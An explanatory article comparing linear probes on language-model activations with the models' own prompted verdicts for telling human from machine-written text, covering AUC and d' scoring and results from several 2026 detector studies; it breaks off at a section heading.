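# Linear probes for AI authorship in a language model's activations, compared with the model's own verdicts

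## What is being compared, and how can a probe and an answer be scored on one scale?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with the model's files can record. A researcher can therefore use a model in two ways to tell human text from machine text, meaning text generated by a language model. The first is to show the model a text and ask whether a human or an AI wrote it. The second is to ignore the model's reply and train a simple classifier to sort the texts using the activations the model computed while processing them. On the same texts, the classifier is often accurate while the model's own replies are often no better than chance.

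The classifier is a linear probe, and the reply is a prompted verdict. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had already found the same mismatch on questions of truth, with probes more accurate than the model's own answers. The most direct comparison for authorship is *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a single-author preprint that applies both measurements to six openly downloadable models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Its authorship texts are confidential or under copyright, so outsiders cannot rerun the authorship tests, but the procedure is public and shows what such a comparison needs.

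### Tokens, layers and positions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 200 tokens produces 6,400 vectors.

Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the vector it receives, so that x becomes x + r(x). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe on image networks, one of which shares this design. In a language model, the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the usual place to take activations from.

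Through attention, the vector at each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the order of the prompt matters. Laubrock's standard prompt, which is in German, begins with a statement that either a human or an AI wrote the following text. The text comes next, in quotation marks, followed by the question of which wrote it and the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). The vectors at the text positions can draw on the opening statement, which names both alternatives, but not on the question. The vectors at the question positions can draw on the text. The answer comes from the vector at the last position after the last layer, so whatever the model has computed about the text can affect the answer only if it reaches that vector, either directly from the text positions or through the question positions.

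A probe can be applied at any of these places, and the choice changes what a good score means. If a probe succeeds at the text positions but fails at the last one, the information has been lost on the way or has taken a form that a linear classifier cannot read. If the probe also succeeds at the last position but the answer is still poor, the information was present where the answer forms, and the remaining computation made little use of it. Studies use the same terms but probe different places. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, take the vector at the last token of the input. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) averages the vectors over all the tokens of a text. Laubrock probes the last position of the whole prompt, after the question, and also probes the text positions for authorship.

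### How to train a probe

Training a probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once, and insist that the measurement must never influence the network.

Quaremba and colleagues use a typical method. They run each text through Llama-3-8B with its weights frozen, store the last-token vector from every layer, and label it 1 for machine text or 0 for human text. They then use principal component analysis to reduce each vector from 4,096 numbers to 100, keeping the directions along which the vectors vary most. (Leaving this step out hardly changes the results.) They fit one logistic regression per layer to these shorter vectors, adjusting weights w and an offset b to make the score w·h + b high when the vector h comes from a machine text and low when it comes from a human text. A penalty on large weights helps prevent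 overfitting. The weights define the authorship direction in activation space for that collection of texts. To score a new text, the researchers compute its vector and measure how far it lies along this direction.

Since the score is only a weighted sum, the probe adds little computation to what the model has already done. It succeeds when the two classes already lie on different sides of a flat boundary. Fitting the probe is also a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

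A probe's score reflects how easily a linear classifier can read information from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Later layers compute only from what earlier layers pass on, so they cannot add information about the input. Yet in Alain and Bengio's image networks, probes did better on deeper layers, where the information was easier for a linear classifier to read. Even layers that have learned nothing can help a probe. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score is therefore evidence about the vectors, and it takes further argument to treat it as evidence about what training put into them.

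The test texts must also be new to the probe. Laubrock's collection of textbook summaries has only 238 texts, while each vector has about 4,000 entries. Some flat boundary will therefore separate the training texts perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one, so success on those texts is not evidence that the probe can detect authorship. Laubrock splits each collection into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and rotates until every text has been tested once. Each human original stays in the same part as the machine versions derived from it, so the probe cannot gain from recognising a topic. As a check, Laubrock repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, and the probes perform at chance.

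The choice of layer can also bias the test, because a researcher who tries thirty layers and reports the best has fitted the layer to the test texts. Laubrock avoids this in comparisons between models by always reporting the layer two thirds of the way through each model.

### How to read a verdict

Searching the model's written reply for "human" or "AI" measures what a user would see, but it yields at most one word per text and doesn't show how close the decision was. Sometimes the reply contains no usable word. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked an eight-billion-parameter model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and 113 of the free replies contained neither permitted answer. Accuracy was 84.8% with free replies and 94.3% when the researchers restricted the choice to the two answer words.

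The alternative skips the writing and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word. The answer log-odds are

log P("AI") − log P("human").

Log-odds of zero mean that "AI" and "human" are equally probable, and a positive value favours "AI". At −1.8, "human" is about six times as probable as "AI". Laubrock scores the answers this way, counting each word's spellings with and without a leading space. Laubrock runs every text through the model twice, once with each order of the options, and averages the two log-odds to remove any preference for an option based on its position. Laubrock also records the combined probability of the two words. If it is below 30%, the model would most likely have produced something else, so Laubrock leaves that condition out of the statistical comparisons.

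Log-odds describe only the next word. If the prompt invites reasoning first, the model answers after generating a rationale, and that answer may not match the probabilities directly after the prompt. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) treats reading those probabilities and reading the final answer as separate procedures. For models that normally reason in a marked block before they answer, Laubrock closes the block with nothing in it. The log-odds can then be read directly, but they describe a model that had no chance to reason.

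Researchers without access to the model's probabilities can still get a graded score by asking the model for a confidence rating along with its answer. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models can tell imagined items from perceived ones, multiplies the rating by +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, then ranks the trials by the result.

Answer log-odds and probe scores are computed in similar ways. A model gets its next-word probabilities by computing a weighted sum of its final vector h for each word in its vocabulary and then normalising the results. The normalisation cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another, so for single-token answers the log-odds equal u·h, where u is the difference between the weight vectors of the two answer words. Villuri and colleagues state that when the choice is restricted to two words, the answer is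 the sign of u·h. A probe on the same vector computes w·h + b, which is also a weighted sum, but its weights are learned from labelled texts rather than from the model's own training.

### One scale for both

Both methods give each text a score, and a higher score means the text seems more like machine text. The scores are in different units, so we compare how the methods rank the texts. The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. An AUC of 1 means every machine text scores above every human text, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

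A model's answers can have low accuracy even when their log-odds rank the texts rather well. In an invented example, four human texts have answer log-odds of −3.0, −2.6, −2.2 and −1.8, and four machine texts have −2.4, −1.6, −1.2 and −0.8. Every value is below zero, so the model labels all eight texts human, for an accuracy of 50%. AUC is computed by comparing each machine text with each human text, which gives sixteen pairs. The machine text at −2.4 scores higher than two of the human texts, and each of the other three scores higher than all four. The machine text therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.875.

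Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how observers pick out faint signals, has names for the two things that accuracy mixes up. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the evidence separates the classes. The criterion, c, measures where the judge puts the threshold between the answers. The step from AUC to d' is short. Suppose the human scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the machine scores follow the same curve moved up by d'. Subtract a random human score from a random machine score. The difference has mean d' and standard deviation √2, so it exceeds zero with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is the AUC. Solving for d' gives

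d' = √2 · z(AUC),

where z is the inverse of Φ. The eight texts have a d' of √2 × 1.15, or about 1.63. For orientation, a d' of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d' of 2 to 0.92.

Real scores may not follow the assumed bell curves. The AUC does not depend on that assumption, which is why *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends the measure. If the two curves are normal but differ in width, the formula still gives the distance between their means, in units of their averaged spread.

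For the criterion, let H be the share of machine texts that the model calls AI, and FA the share of human texts that it calls AI. Then, in the standard form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses,

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(FA)).

Here a positive c means a bias towards "human". H and FA are both 0 if a model always answers "human", and both 1 if it always answers "AI". In either case z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. In the example, this changes both rates from 0 to 0.5/5 = 0.1, and c is 1.28.

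The table follows the eight numbers through three changes: raising every score by the same amount, exchanging the labels, and doing both.

| Case | Human texts | Machine texts | Accuracy | AUC | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.0, −2.6, −2.2, −1.8 | −2.4, −1.6, −1.2, −0.8 | 50% | 0.875 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| All scores raised by 1.7 | −1.3, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1 | −0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 87.5% | 0.875 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
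| Labels exchanged | −2.4, −1.6, −1.2, −0.8 | −3.0, −2.6, −2.2, −1.8 | 50% | 0.125 | −1.63 | 1.28 |
| Labels exchanged, scores raised by 1.7 | −0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −1.3, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1 | 12.5% | 0.125 | −1.63 | 0.38 |

Raising the original scores increases accuracy from 50% to 87.5% without changing the AUC. Something similar happens in practice. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The log-odds behind those answers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Fitting one threshold raised accuracy to 81%.

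With the labels exchanged, the model still calls every text human and still scores 50%, so accuracy cannot distinguish this case from the original. But the AUC is now 0.125, and the human texts tend to have the higher log-odds for "AI". A bias towards one answer cannot cause this, because it adds the same constant to every score and leaves all sixteen comparisons between human and machine texts unchanged. Moving the threshold doesn't help either, since labelling the higher scores "AI" gets at most half of these texts right at any threshold. For the AUC to be reliably below 0.5, some property that is more common in the human texts has to push the log-odds towards "AI". A tendency to call all formal prose machine-made would do this in a collection where the humans write more formally. That tendency is also a bias in the everyday sense, but it depends on the text, so it affects the order of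 the scores.

A low AUC can arise by chance when there are few texts. With four texts in each class, a score that carried no information would produce an AUC of 0.125 or lower about 6% of the time. Laubrock therefore reports confidence intervals for the d' values, obtained by recomputing d' on many random resamples of the source groups.

Small collections also limit how high d' can go. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1, for which z is infinite, so Laubrock caps the AUC at 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the number of texts in the smaller class. The largest possible d' is then 3.64 for 100 pairs and 4.54 for 748. For four texts per class the cap is 0.875, so the toy example already has the highest d' this rule allows. Two methods at the cap get the same d' even if their performance differs.

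Unequal class sizes do not distort the AUC, because it compares pairs with one text from each class. Laubrock's collection of chat messages contains 239 machine texts and 61 human ones, so a model that always answered "AI" would be right 80% of the time. However, its hit and false-alarm rates would both be 100%, showing that its answers did not distinguish the two classes. Psychologists also score people this way. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) uses the AUC to measure how well participants distinguish a model's legal advice from a lawyer's, separately from their general readiness to suspect either source.

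A d' computed from log-odds describes an ordering of texts that a chatbot user never sees. A model that calls every text human is useless as a detector, even if its log-odds separate human from AI text well. The measure still suits a comparison with probes, because a badly placed threshold can't explain any gap that remains.

### What the labels give the probe

Putting both measurements on one scale does not make the comparison fair, because the probe learns from labelled texts, usually from the same collection as the test, while the prompted model gets only a question. Liu and colleagues say this makes the probes' lead unsurprising in their own results on truth. They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, on correct question–answer pairs. Its answers then beat a probe of the original model on two of three datasets, by 6.9% and 4.0%, and trailed it by 1.7% on the third.

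Using the AUC removes some of the probe's advantage over the model's own answers. Labels are used to set the probe's threshold, and the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. But labels also determine which properties of the text the probe uses and which author each property points to, and no choice of score can remove that advantage. A probe tested on texts like those it trained on should score above 0.5 whenever there is a difference to find. The model's answers can depend on the same properties and still score well below 0.5 if the model associates them with the wrong author.

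A probe doesn't need many labels either. Quaremba and colleagues' probes came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training texts. Even that few examples show the probe what machine text looks like in this particular collection, which the question put to the model doesn't specify. The probe learns "AI" as the machine half of the texts at hand, while the prompted model relies on whatever meaning its training has attached to the word. That meaning may fit essays from an older chatbot better than messages that a current one wrote to sound like a student. The two measurements can therefore differ even if the model makes no error in turning its activations into an answer.

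Laubrock narrows the difference by putting 2, 8 or 16 labelled texts, half of them written by humans, in the model's prompt before the text to be judged. Sixteen examples are still far fewer than the roughly 270 that a probe learns from in the chat collection.

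## How accurately do linear probes separate human text from machine text?

When the test texts resemble the training texts, a linear probe usually reaches an AUC above 0.9, and on some collections it makes almost no mistakes. On unfamiliar kinds of text, its AUC drops by a few hundredths on average. It does worst on human writing that a language model has only continued or restyled. Most of this evidence comes from researchers who want to build detectors. They use the probed model as a measuring instrument, and other models wrote most of the machine texts in their tests.

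### Sixteen collections of text

Quaremba and colleagues ran the broadest test. They built two detectors from the last-token vectors of Llama-3-8B, which they reduced to 100 numbers per layer. The averaged probe fits one logistic regression per layer, scales each regression's weights to a vector of length 1, projects the text's activations onto that vector, and averages the 32 results. The joint probe joins the 32 reduced vectors and fits a single regression to all 3,200 numbers, so it can also learn how much weight to give each layer.

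The texts come from four public benchmarks. DetectRL covers different subject areas, MultiSocial covers different languages on social media, RAID covers different generating models, and TSM-Bench covers different writing tasks on Wikipedia. The researchers took four subsets from each benchmark, with 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts per subset, half of them written by humans. The subsets also vary in other ways. For example, a DetectRL subject area contains texts from several models, including paraphrased or garbled versions meant to evade detection.

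For comparison, the researchers ran 16 existing detectors. Eight need no labelled texts, and most of them measure how predictable a text is to a language model or how much a model changes the text when rewriting it. The other eight rely on labelled texts. The strongest was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, after the researchers fine-tuned all its weights on the same training texts as the probes.

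The table gives AUCs for the averaged probe and RoBERTa. "Same" means the training and test texts come from one subset. "Other" means the detector was trained on a different subset of the same benchmark, and each "Other" figure is the mean of three such transfers.

| Benchmark | Test texts | Probe, same | RoBERTa, same | Probe, other | RoBERTa, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | arXiv | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.911 |
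| | Reddit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.874 |
| | Yelp | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.849 |
| | News | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.778 |
| MultiSocial | English | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.851 |
| | German | 0.934 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.787 |
| | Russian | 0.921 | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.778 |
| | Chinese | 0.944 | 0.847 | 0.870 | 0.639 |
| RAID | Cohere | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.927 | 0.912 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.955 |
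| | Llama | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.969 |
| | Mistral | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 |
| TSM-Bench | First paragraph | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.951 | 0.832 |
| | Extended paragraph | 0.942 | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.737 |
| | Summary | 0.978 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.845 |
| | Style transfer | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.856 | 0.738 |

Averaged over all 16 subsets, the probe's AUC drops from 0.968 to 0.933 when the kind of text changes, while RoBERTa's drops from 0.920 to 0.838. The averaged probe's mean gain over the best rival on each subset is 5.7 points (hundredths of AUC). The paper's abstract reports a gain of 11 points on unfamiliar text, which is near the top of the range. The joint probe does about as well as the averaged probe on familiar text and slightly worse on unfamiliar text. On news and on Chinese posts, it scores below one older detector. Quaremba and colleagues suspect that on news it had overfitted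 to the cues of formal writing.

The perfect scores on DetectRL provide little evidence about activations in particular, because RoBERTa gets almost the same scores from the text alone. DetectRL's machine texts also come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Instant, PaLM and Llama-2-70B, which are all several generations behind current models.

TSM-Bench is harder. In its extended paragraphs, a model continued a text that a person had begun, so the "machine" texts are partly human. In style transfer, a model made small stylistic changes to short texts. Detectors that rely on predictability fail on this benchmark. Binoculars, which compares how surprising a text is to two related models, scores between 0.49 and 0.63 on the four tasks. The averaged probe scores 0.94 on extended paragraphs, but only 0.81 when trained on the other three tasks instead, a drop in sensitivity (d') from 2.2 to 1.2.

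All these transfers are between subsets of one benchmark, so a quirk in how its makers collected the texts could raise the probe's accuracy on every subset. Quaremba and colleagues find that probe directions from different benchmarks are moderately similar, but they say their results don't establish a universal direction for machine text.

### How much text, training and model a probe needs

A probe needs only ten to a hundred labelled texts, and with that few, its results vary less from one random sample to the next than RoBERTa's do. The main version of this experiment still used all 1,500 texts, without their labels, to find the 100 principal components. The researchers got nearly the same curves when they skipped that step and gave the probe the full vectors.

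The averaged probe can also classify short texts. On arXiv abstracts cut to 25 characters, which is four or five words, it has an AUC of 0.85, slightly below RoBERTa's 0.87. For the probe to do this well with so few words, people and models must tend to open their abstracts differently. Its AUC rises to 0.97 at 125 characters and is nearly perfect at 400.

The probed model does not have to be large. On the four Wikipedia tasks, replacing Llama-3-8B with Qwen-0.6B, a model less than a tenth its size, lowers the score by 0.005 to 0.036. Using Qwen-32B raises it by 0.013 to 0.048. So even models far too weak to reason well about who wrote a text have information about its authorship in their activations.

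On familiar text, single-layer probes improve steeply up to about layer 5 of 32 and then level off. On unfamiliar text, they keep improving until about layer 10 and get somewhat worse in the last layers. Quaremba and colleagues link the early rise to low-level features of text and the late decline to the later layers being more specialised.

Their averaged probe's score also correlates strongly with how much a model has edited a human text, although nobody trained the probes to measure this. In a small follow-up, the researchers set two thresholds on the score to sort 200 texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. The probe's accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 65.2% for RoBERTa. It almost always classified the fully generated texts correctly, and most of its mistakes were between human and AI-edited texts.

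### Why a flat boundary is enough

Quaremba and colleagues trained small neural networks on the activations of a middle layer to test whether a curved boundary would separate the classes better than a probe's flat one. The more non-linear the network, the lower its AUC on both familiar and unfamiliar text. They conclude that the true boundary is mostly flat. Overfitting could produce the same decline, since a more flexible classifier also fits chance patterns in the training texts. Under either explanation, a linear probe doesn't seem to perform worse than a non-linear one.

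To explain this, the researchers compared the shapes that the two classes take in activation space. At each layer, the human texts form one cloud of points and the machine texts another. The singular values of a cloud, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far it extends along each of its main axes, beginning with the longest. Three of the four measures they used depend on these values:

- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is axis i's share of the squared singular values. It is high when the cloud spreads evenly along many axes.
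- Effective rank is the exponential of the same sum, computed with shares of the singular values themselves. It is roughly the number of axes the cloud makes real use of.
- Anisotropy is σ₁² / Σ σᵢ², the share of the total variance that lies along the longest axis.
- Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe how the points lie relative to their neighbours. The researchers estimate it from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

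A cloud with four equally long axes has an entropy of 1.39, an effective rank of 4 and an anisotropy of 0.25. If one axis is seven times as long as the other three, the entropy falls to 0.28 and the effective rank to 2.6, while the anisotropy rises to 0.94.

In Llama-3-8B, the activations of machine texts have lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension than those of human texts and, in most middle and later layers, higher anisotropy. This means that machine texts vary in fewer ways than human texts do. Quaremba and colleagues found this pattern first in Wikipedia articles and then in texts from the other benchmarks, though it was less clear where a collection mixed several generators or included attempts to evade detection.

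They call this a plausible explanation of why the classes separate, but it is incomplete because the four measures describe each cloud's shape and not its position. The probe uses the distance between the clouds along some direction, relative to their spread in that direction, so it can easily separate two clouds of identical shape if they are far apart. If both clouds had the same centre and one was narrower, the measures would differ, but no flat boundary could separate the classes well. The measures show that machine text is more uniform, which could make its cloud easier to separate, but they don't explain why the clouds are in different places.

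### When the probed model wrote the texts

*LLM Self-Recognition* tests a narrower case, in which the probed model wrote the machine texts itself. Four models summarised 8,192 short BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and the BBC's own summaries served as the human texts. Summaries of about 25 to 45 tokens leave little room for style, so they should be hard for any detector to classify.

The researchers applied linear discriminant analysis to the averaged activations of each summary. This method finds a direction without the step-by-step fitting that logistic regression needs. It computes the mean vector of each class, μ_AI and μ_human, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary within a class. The weights are

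w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_AI − μ_human).

The difference between the means points from human to machine text, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which texts vary a lot regardless of authorship. With thousands of dimensions, Σ has millions of entries and is hard to estimate, so the researchers blended their estimate with a simpler matrix to keep the inverse stable.

The baseline was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the tokens. A model should have lower perplexity on its own summaries than on a journalist's. The table gives AUCs for both methods, with and without the prompt that contains the article.

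| Model | Probe, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.9999 | 0.323 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.992 | 0.479 | 0.9999 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.990 | 0.475 | 0.9996 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.986 | 0.523 | 0.998 | 0.971 |

Perplexity works almost as well as the probe when the model is given the article. Without the article, the Llama models assign about the same perplexity to their own summaries as to the BBC's, and Ministral assigns lower perplexity to the BBC's than to its own. The researchers suspect that the BBC texts were in Ministral's training data. The probe works almost as well without the article as with it. However, it has the advantage of training on thousands of labelled summaries and using thousands of numbers per text, while perplexity is a single number computed without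 labels.

The probe's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers removed all capitals and punctuation and kept only the tenth of the pairs that were closest in length. They ran this test because the summaries differ in length, which could account for part of the probe's success. The BBC summaries average 26 tokens, the Llama models' 27 to 31, and Ministral's 44. Probes trained on one news topic also worked on the others, with AUCs of at least 0.994 for Llama-3.1-8B.

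The choice of layer makes little difference here. The first layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives an AUC of about 0.97, within two points of the best layer. In the Wikipedia tests of Quaremba and colleagues, the first layer alone gave between 0.54 and 0.63, probably because they use the vector at the last token, while the Llama-3.1-8B result uses an average over all tokens. After one layer, the last token's vector still mostly reflects that token, which is often a full stop. The average reflects every word in the text, even before the model has done much to combine them. The probe's success at this stage suggests that word choice carries much of the information.

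Despite the paper's title, the Llama probes are better described as detecting machine text than as detecting a model's own writing. Each probe was trained to separate one model's summaries from human ones and saw no other model's text. The Llama-3.1-8B probe still reached 98.7% accuracy on summaries by Ministral, slightly higher than its 98.0% on Llama-3.1-8B's own. The same is true of the two smaller Llama models. The Ministral probe transfers much less well. Its accuracy drops from 99.9% on Ministral's summaries to between 77% and 81% on those by Llama models, so some of what it uses is specific to Ministral.

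Neither *LLM Self-Recognition* nor Quaremba and colleagues asked the probed model who had written a text. Their results therefore show how well a probe can do, but not how it compares with the model's own verdict. Perplexity can't substitute for that verdict because it measures how well the model predicts a text. A model might name the author correctly even when its perplexity carries no information about authorship, or answer wrongly when it does.

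### Other ways to choose the direction

Detectors built on activations differ mainly in how they choose the direction along which they score a text. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) compared three methods. They averaged the activations of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, over the tokens of each text, then computed one direction per layer using logistic regression, the difference between the class means, or the first principal component of the differences between machine and human texts. Unlike a plain probe, *SV-Detect* then uses a second logistic regression to combine the scores from all layers into one.

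With directions from logistic regression, the detector reaches AUCs of at least 0.998 on familiar DetectRL texts. Logistic regression also performs best when the detector is applied to a different subject area, where the other two methods, the difference between means and the first principal component, come close to chance in the worst cases. An invented example with two dimensions shows how the difference between means can fail. Suppose machine texts average 2 units higher than human texts on a dimension such as formality, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. On a second dimension they average only 1 unit higher, but the standard deviation is 0.25. The difference between the means is (2, 1), which gives more weight to formality, and scores along it have a d' of 0.6 and an AUC of 0.67. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance, which shifts almost all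 the weight to the second dimension and raises the d' to 4.0 and the AUC to 0.998. The first principal component can fail in a similar way because it follows whatever varies most in the differences between the texts, which may be their topic or length.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also tested transfer from one benchmark to another. They built directions from about 800 pairs of texts, most of which matched a human original with a version polished by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and applied the detector to DetectRL. The AUC stayed above 0.93 in every subject area and above 0.86 for every generating model. This is stronger evidence than transfer within a benchmark that the detector doesn't depend on a quirk of one dataset. The detector may still be picking up ordinary style, since simple counts of stylistic features reach AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91 on the same two benchmarks.

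*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) uses the difference between the class means but changes the activations first. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden states of a middle layer, which alters what the later layers compute. Training adjusts this vector to move the two classes further apart and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On DetectRL, a detector trained on one model's texts reaches an AUC of at least 0.983 on another's. The method breaks Alain and Bengio's rule that a probe must not influence the network. The result therefore shows that the classes separate well in a modified model, which is weaker evidence about the original model's activations.

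Their tests also show that a detector with a high AUC can still miss many machine texts when few false positives are allowed. Trained on ChatGPT's texts and tested on Claude's, the detector has an AUC of 0.983, but it misses 17% of the machine texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the human texts. Polishing the machine texts reduces detection far more, lowering the AUC from 0.989 to 0.821 and the share caught at the same false-positive rate from 97% to 24%. The AUC also depends on the observer model. It is 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.685 with Mistral-7B.

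### The conflicting figures for RepreGuard

*RepreGuard* (2025) is the oldest of these three detectors, and published estimates of its accuracy differ widely. It computes the difference in activations between paired human and machine texts, and uses the first principal component of these differences as its direction at each layer. A text's score is its average projection over tokens and layers. The method uses labels only to form the pairs and set a threshold, whereas a plain probe fits weights to separate the classes. In the paper's own tests on DetectRL, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it reaches an average AUC of 0.963 on text from the generator it learned from and 0.935 on text from other generators.

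Quaremba and colleagues report much lower figures. In their tests, *RepreGuard* does well only on DetectRL's familiar texts, with AUCs from 0.90 to 0.98. On the four Wikipedia tasks, its AUC is between 0.50 and 0.60 even without a change of task. On unfamiliar texts, its AUC ranges from 0.49 to 0.77 across all four benchmarks. Quaremba and colleagues ran these tests to promote a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from *RepreGuard*.

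The scoring also has a problem. All sixteen in-domain AUCs reported for *RepreGuard* are multiples of 0.002, which is one text in 500. Ranking 250 human and 250 machine texts involves 62,500 comparisons, so an AUC computed from that ranking would almost never land on such round values sixteen times. The values fit an AUC computed from yes/no decisions, which equals the average accuracy on the two classes, (H + 1 − FA)/2, where H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. An AUC computed this way depends on the threshold.

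The original paper appears to have scored its detectors in the same way. Binoculars needs no training, so its AUC on Claude's texts should not depend on any training set. But *RepreGuard* reports AUCs for it from 0.57 to 0.74, depending on which model's texts set the threshold. Liang and Li later reran the RepreGuard detector on the same benchmark and got AUCs between 0.951 and 0.999 for every combination of training and test generator. Training on ChatGPT's texts and testing on Claude's gave 0.983, compared with 0.850 in the original paper. Liang and Li were promoting a rival method, which makes their favourable figures for RepreGuard more credible.

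The threshold probably doesn't explain everything. Liang and Li changed only the generator, whereas Quaremba and colleagues also changed the subject area, the language and the task. The experiments with *SV-Detect* suggest that a direction based on principal components generalizes poorly across subject areas. With GPT-Neo-2.7B as its observer, *RepreGuard* had an AUC of about 0.50, but Vishnyakov and Gaintseva got nearly perfect results on the same benchmark from the same model using directions from logistic regression. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the texts, but *RepreGuard*'s direction seems not to have captured it.

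*RepreGuard* also includes a baseline that asks a language model about each text. Its AUCs on the four generators' texts are between 0.52 and 0.575, barely above chance, on a benchmark where good probes approach 1. These figures again come from yes/no answers, so we can't tell from them whether the model ranked the texts badly or just set its threshold in the wrong place.

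## How well do models judge authorship when they are asked?

Most language models released before 2026 judge authorship poorly, and many give nearly every text the same answer. The strongest commercial models released since mid-2026 do about as well as trained detectors on public benchmarks, where the texts average about 750 words. Short messages written to pass as a student's are harder. When Laubrock tested four commercial models from early 2026 on such messages, the models classified hardly any as machine-made, even among those they had written themselves.

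Bhattacharjee and Liu examined in 2024 whether ChatGPT could detect AI-generated text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a model's verdicts on authorship can be strongly biased towards one class. Laubrock cites another 2024 test, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged transcripts of Turing-test conversations and did worse than chance.

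### Small models and one-word answers

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compares prompted models with trained detectors on two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs people's answers on finance, medicine and other subjects with ChatGPT's. ELI5 pairs answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with answers the researchers generated with Mistral-7B. Machine answers tend to be longer, so the researchers matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length.

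The score for each of six open models comes from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" when asked for a one-word answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, received a different prompt, described below. Each cell gives the AUC on HC3, then on ELI5.

| Model | Question only | With labelled examples | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.59 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.63 | – |
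| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.77 |

The two smallest models are close to chance. The larger open models score between 0.66 and 0.81 with the question alone, so their answers carry some information about authorship.

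Trained detectors do far better on the same collections. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on one collection, has an AUC above 0.999 on new texts from it and about 0.97 on the other collection. But RoBERTa was fine-tuned on thousands of labelled texts. Perplexity is a fairer comparison because it needs no labelled texts, only the knowledge that machine text is usually more predictable. Perplexity computed with the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) gives an AUC of 0.91 on both collections. None of the open models reaches that AUC with any of the prompts.

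### How the wording changes the verdict

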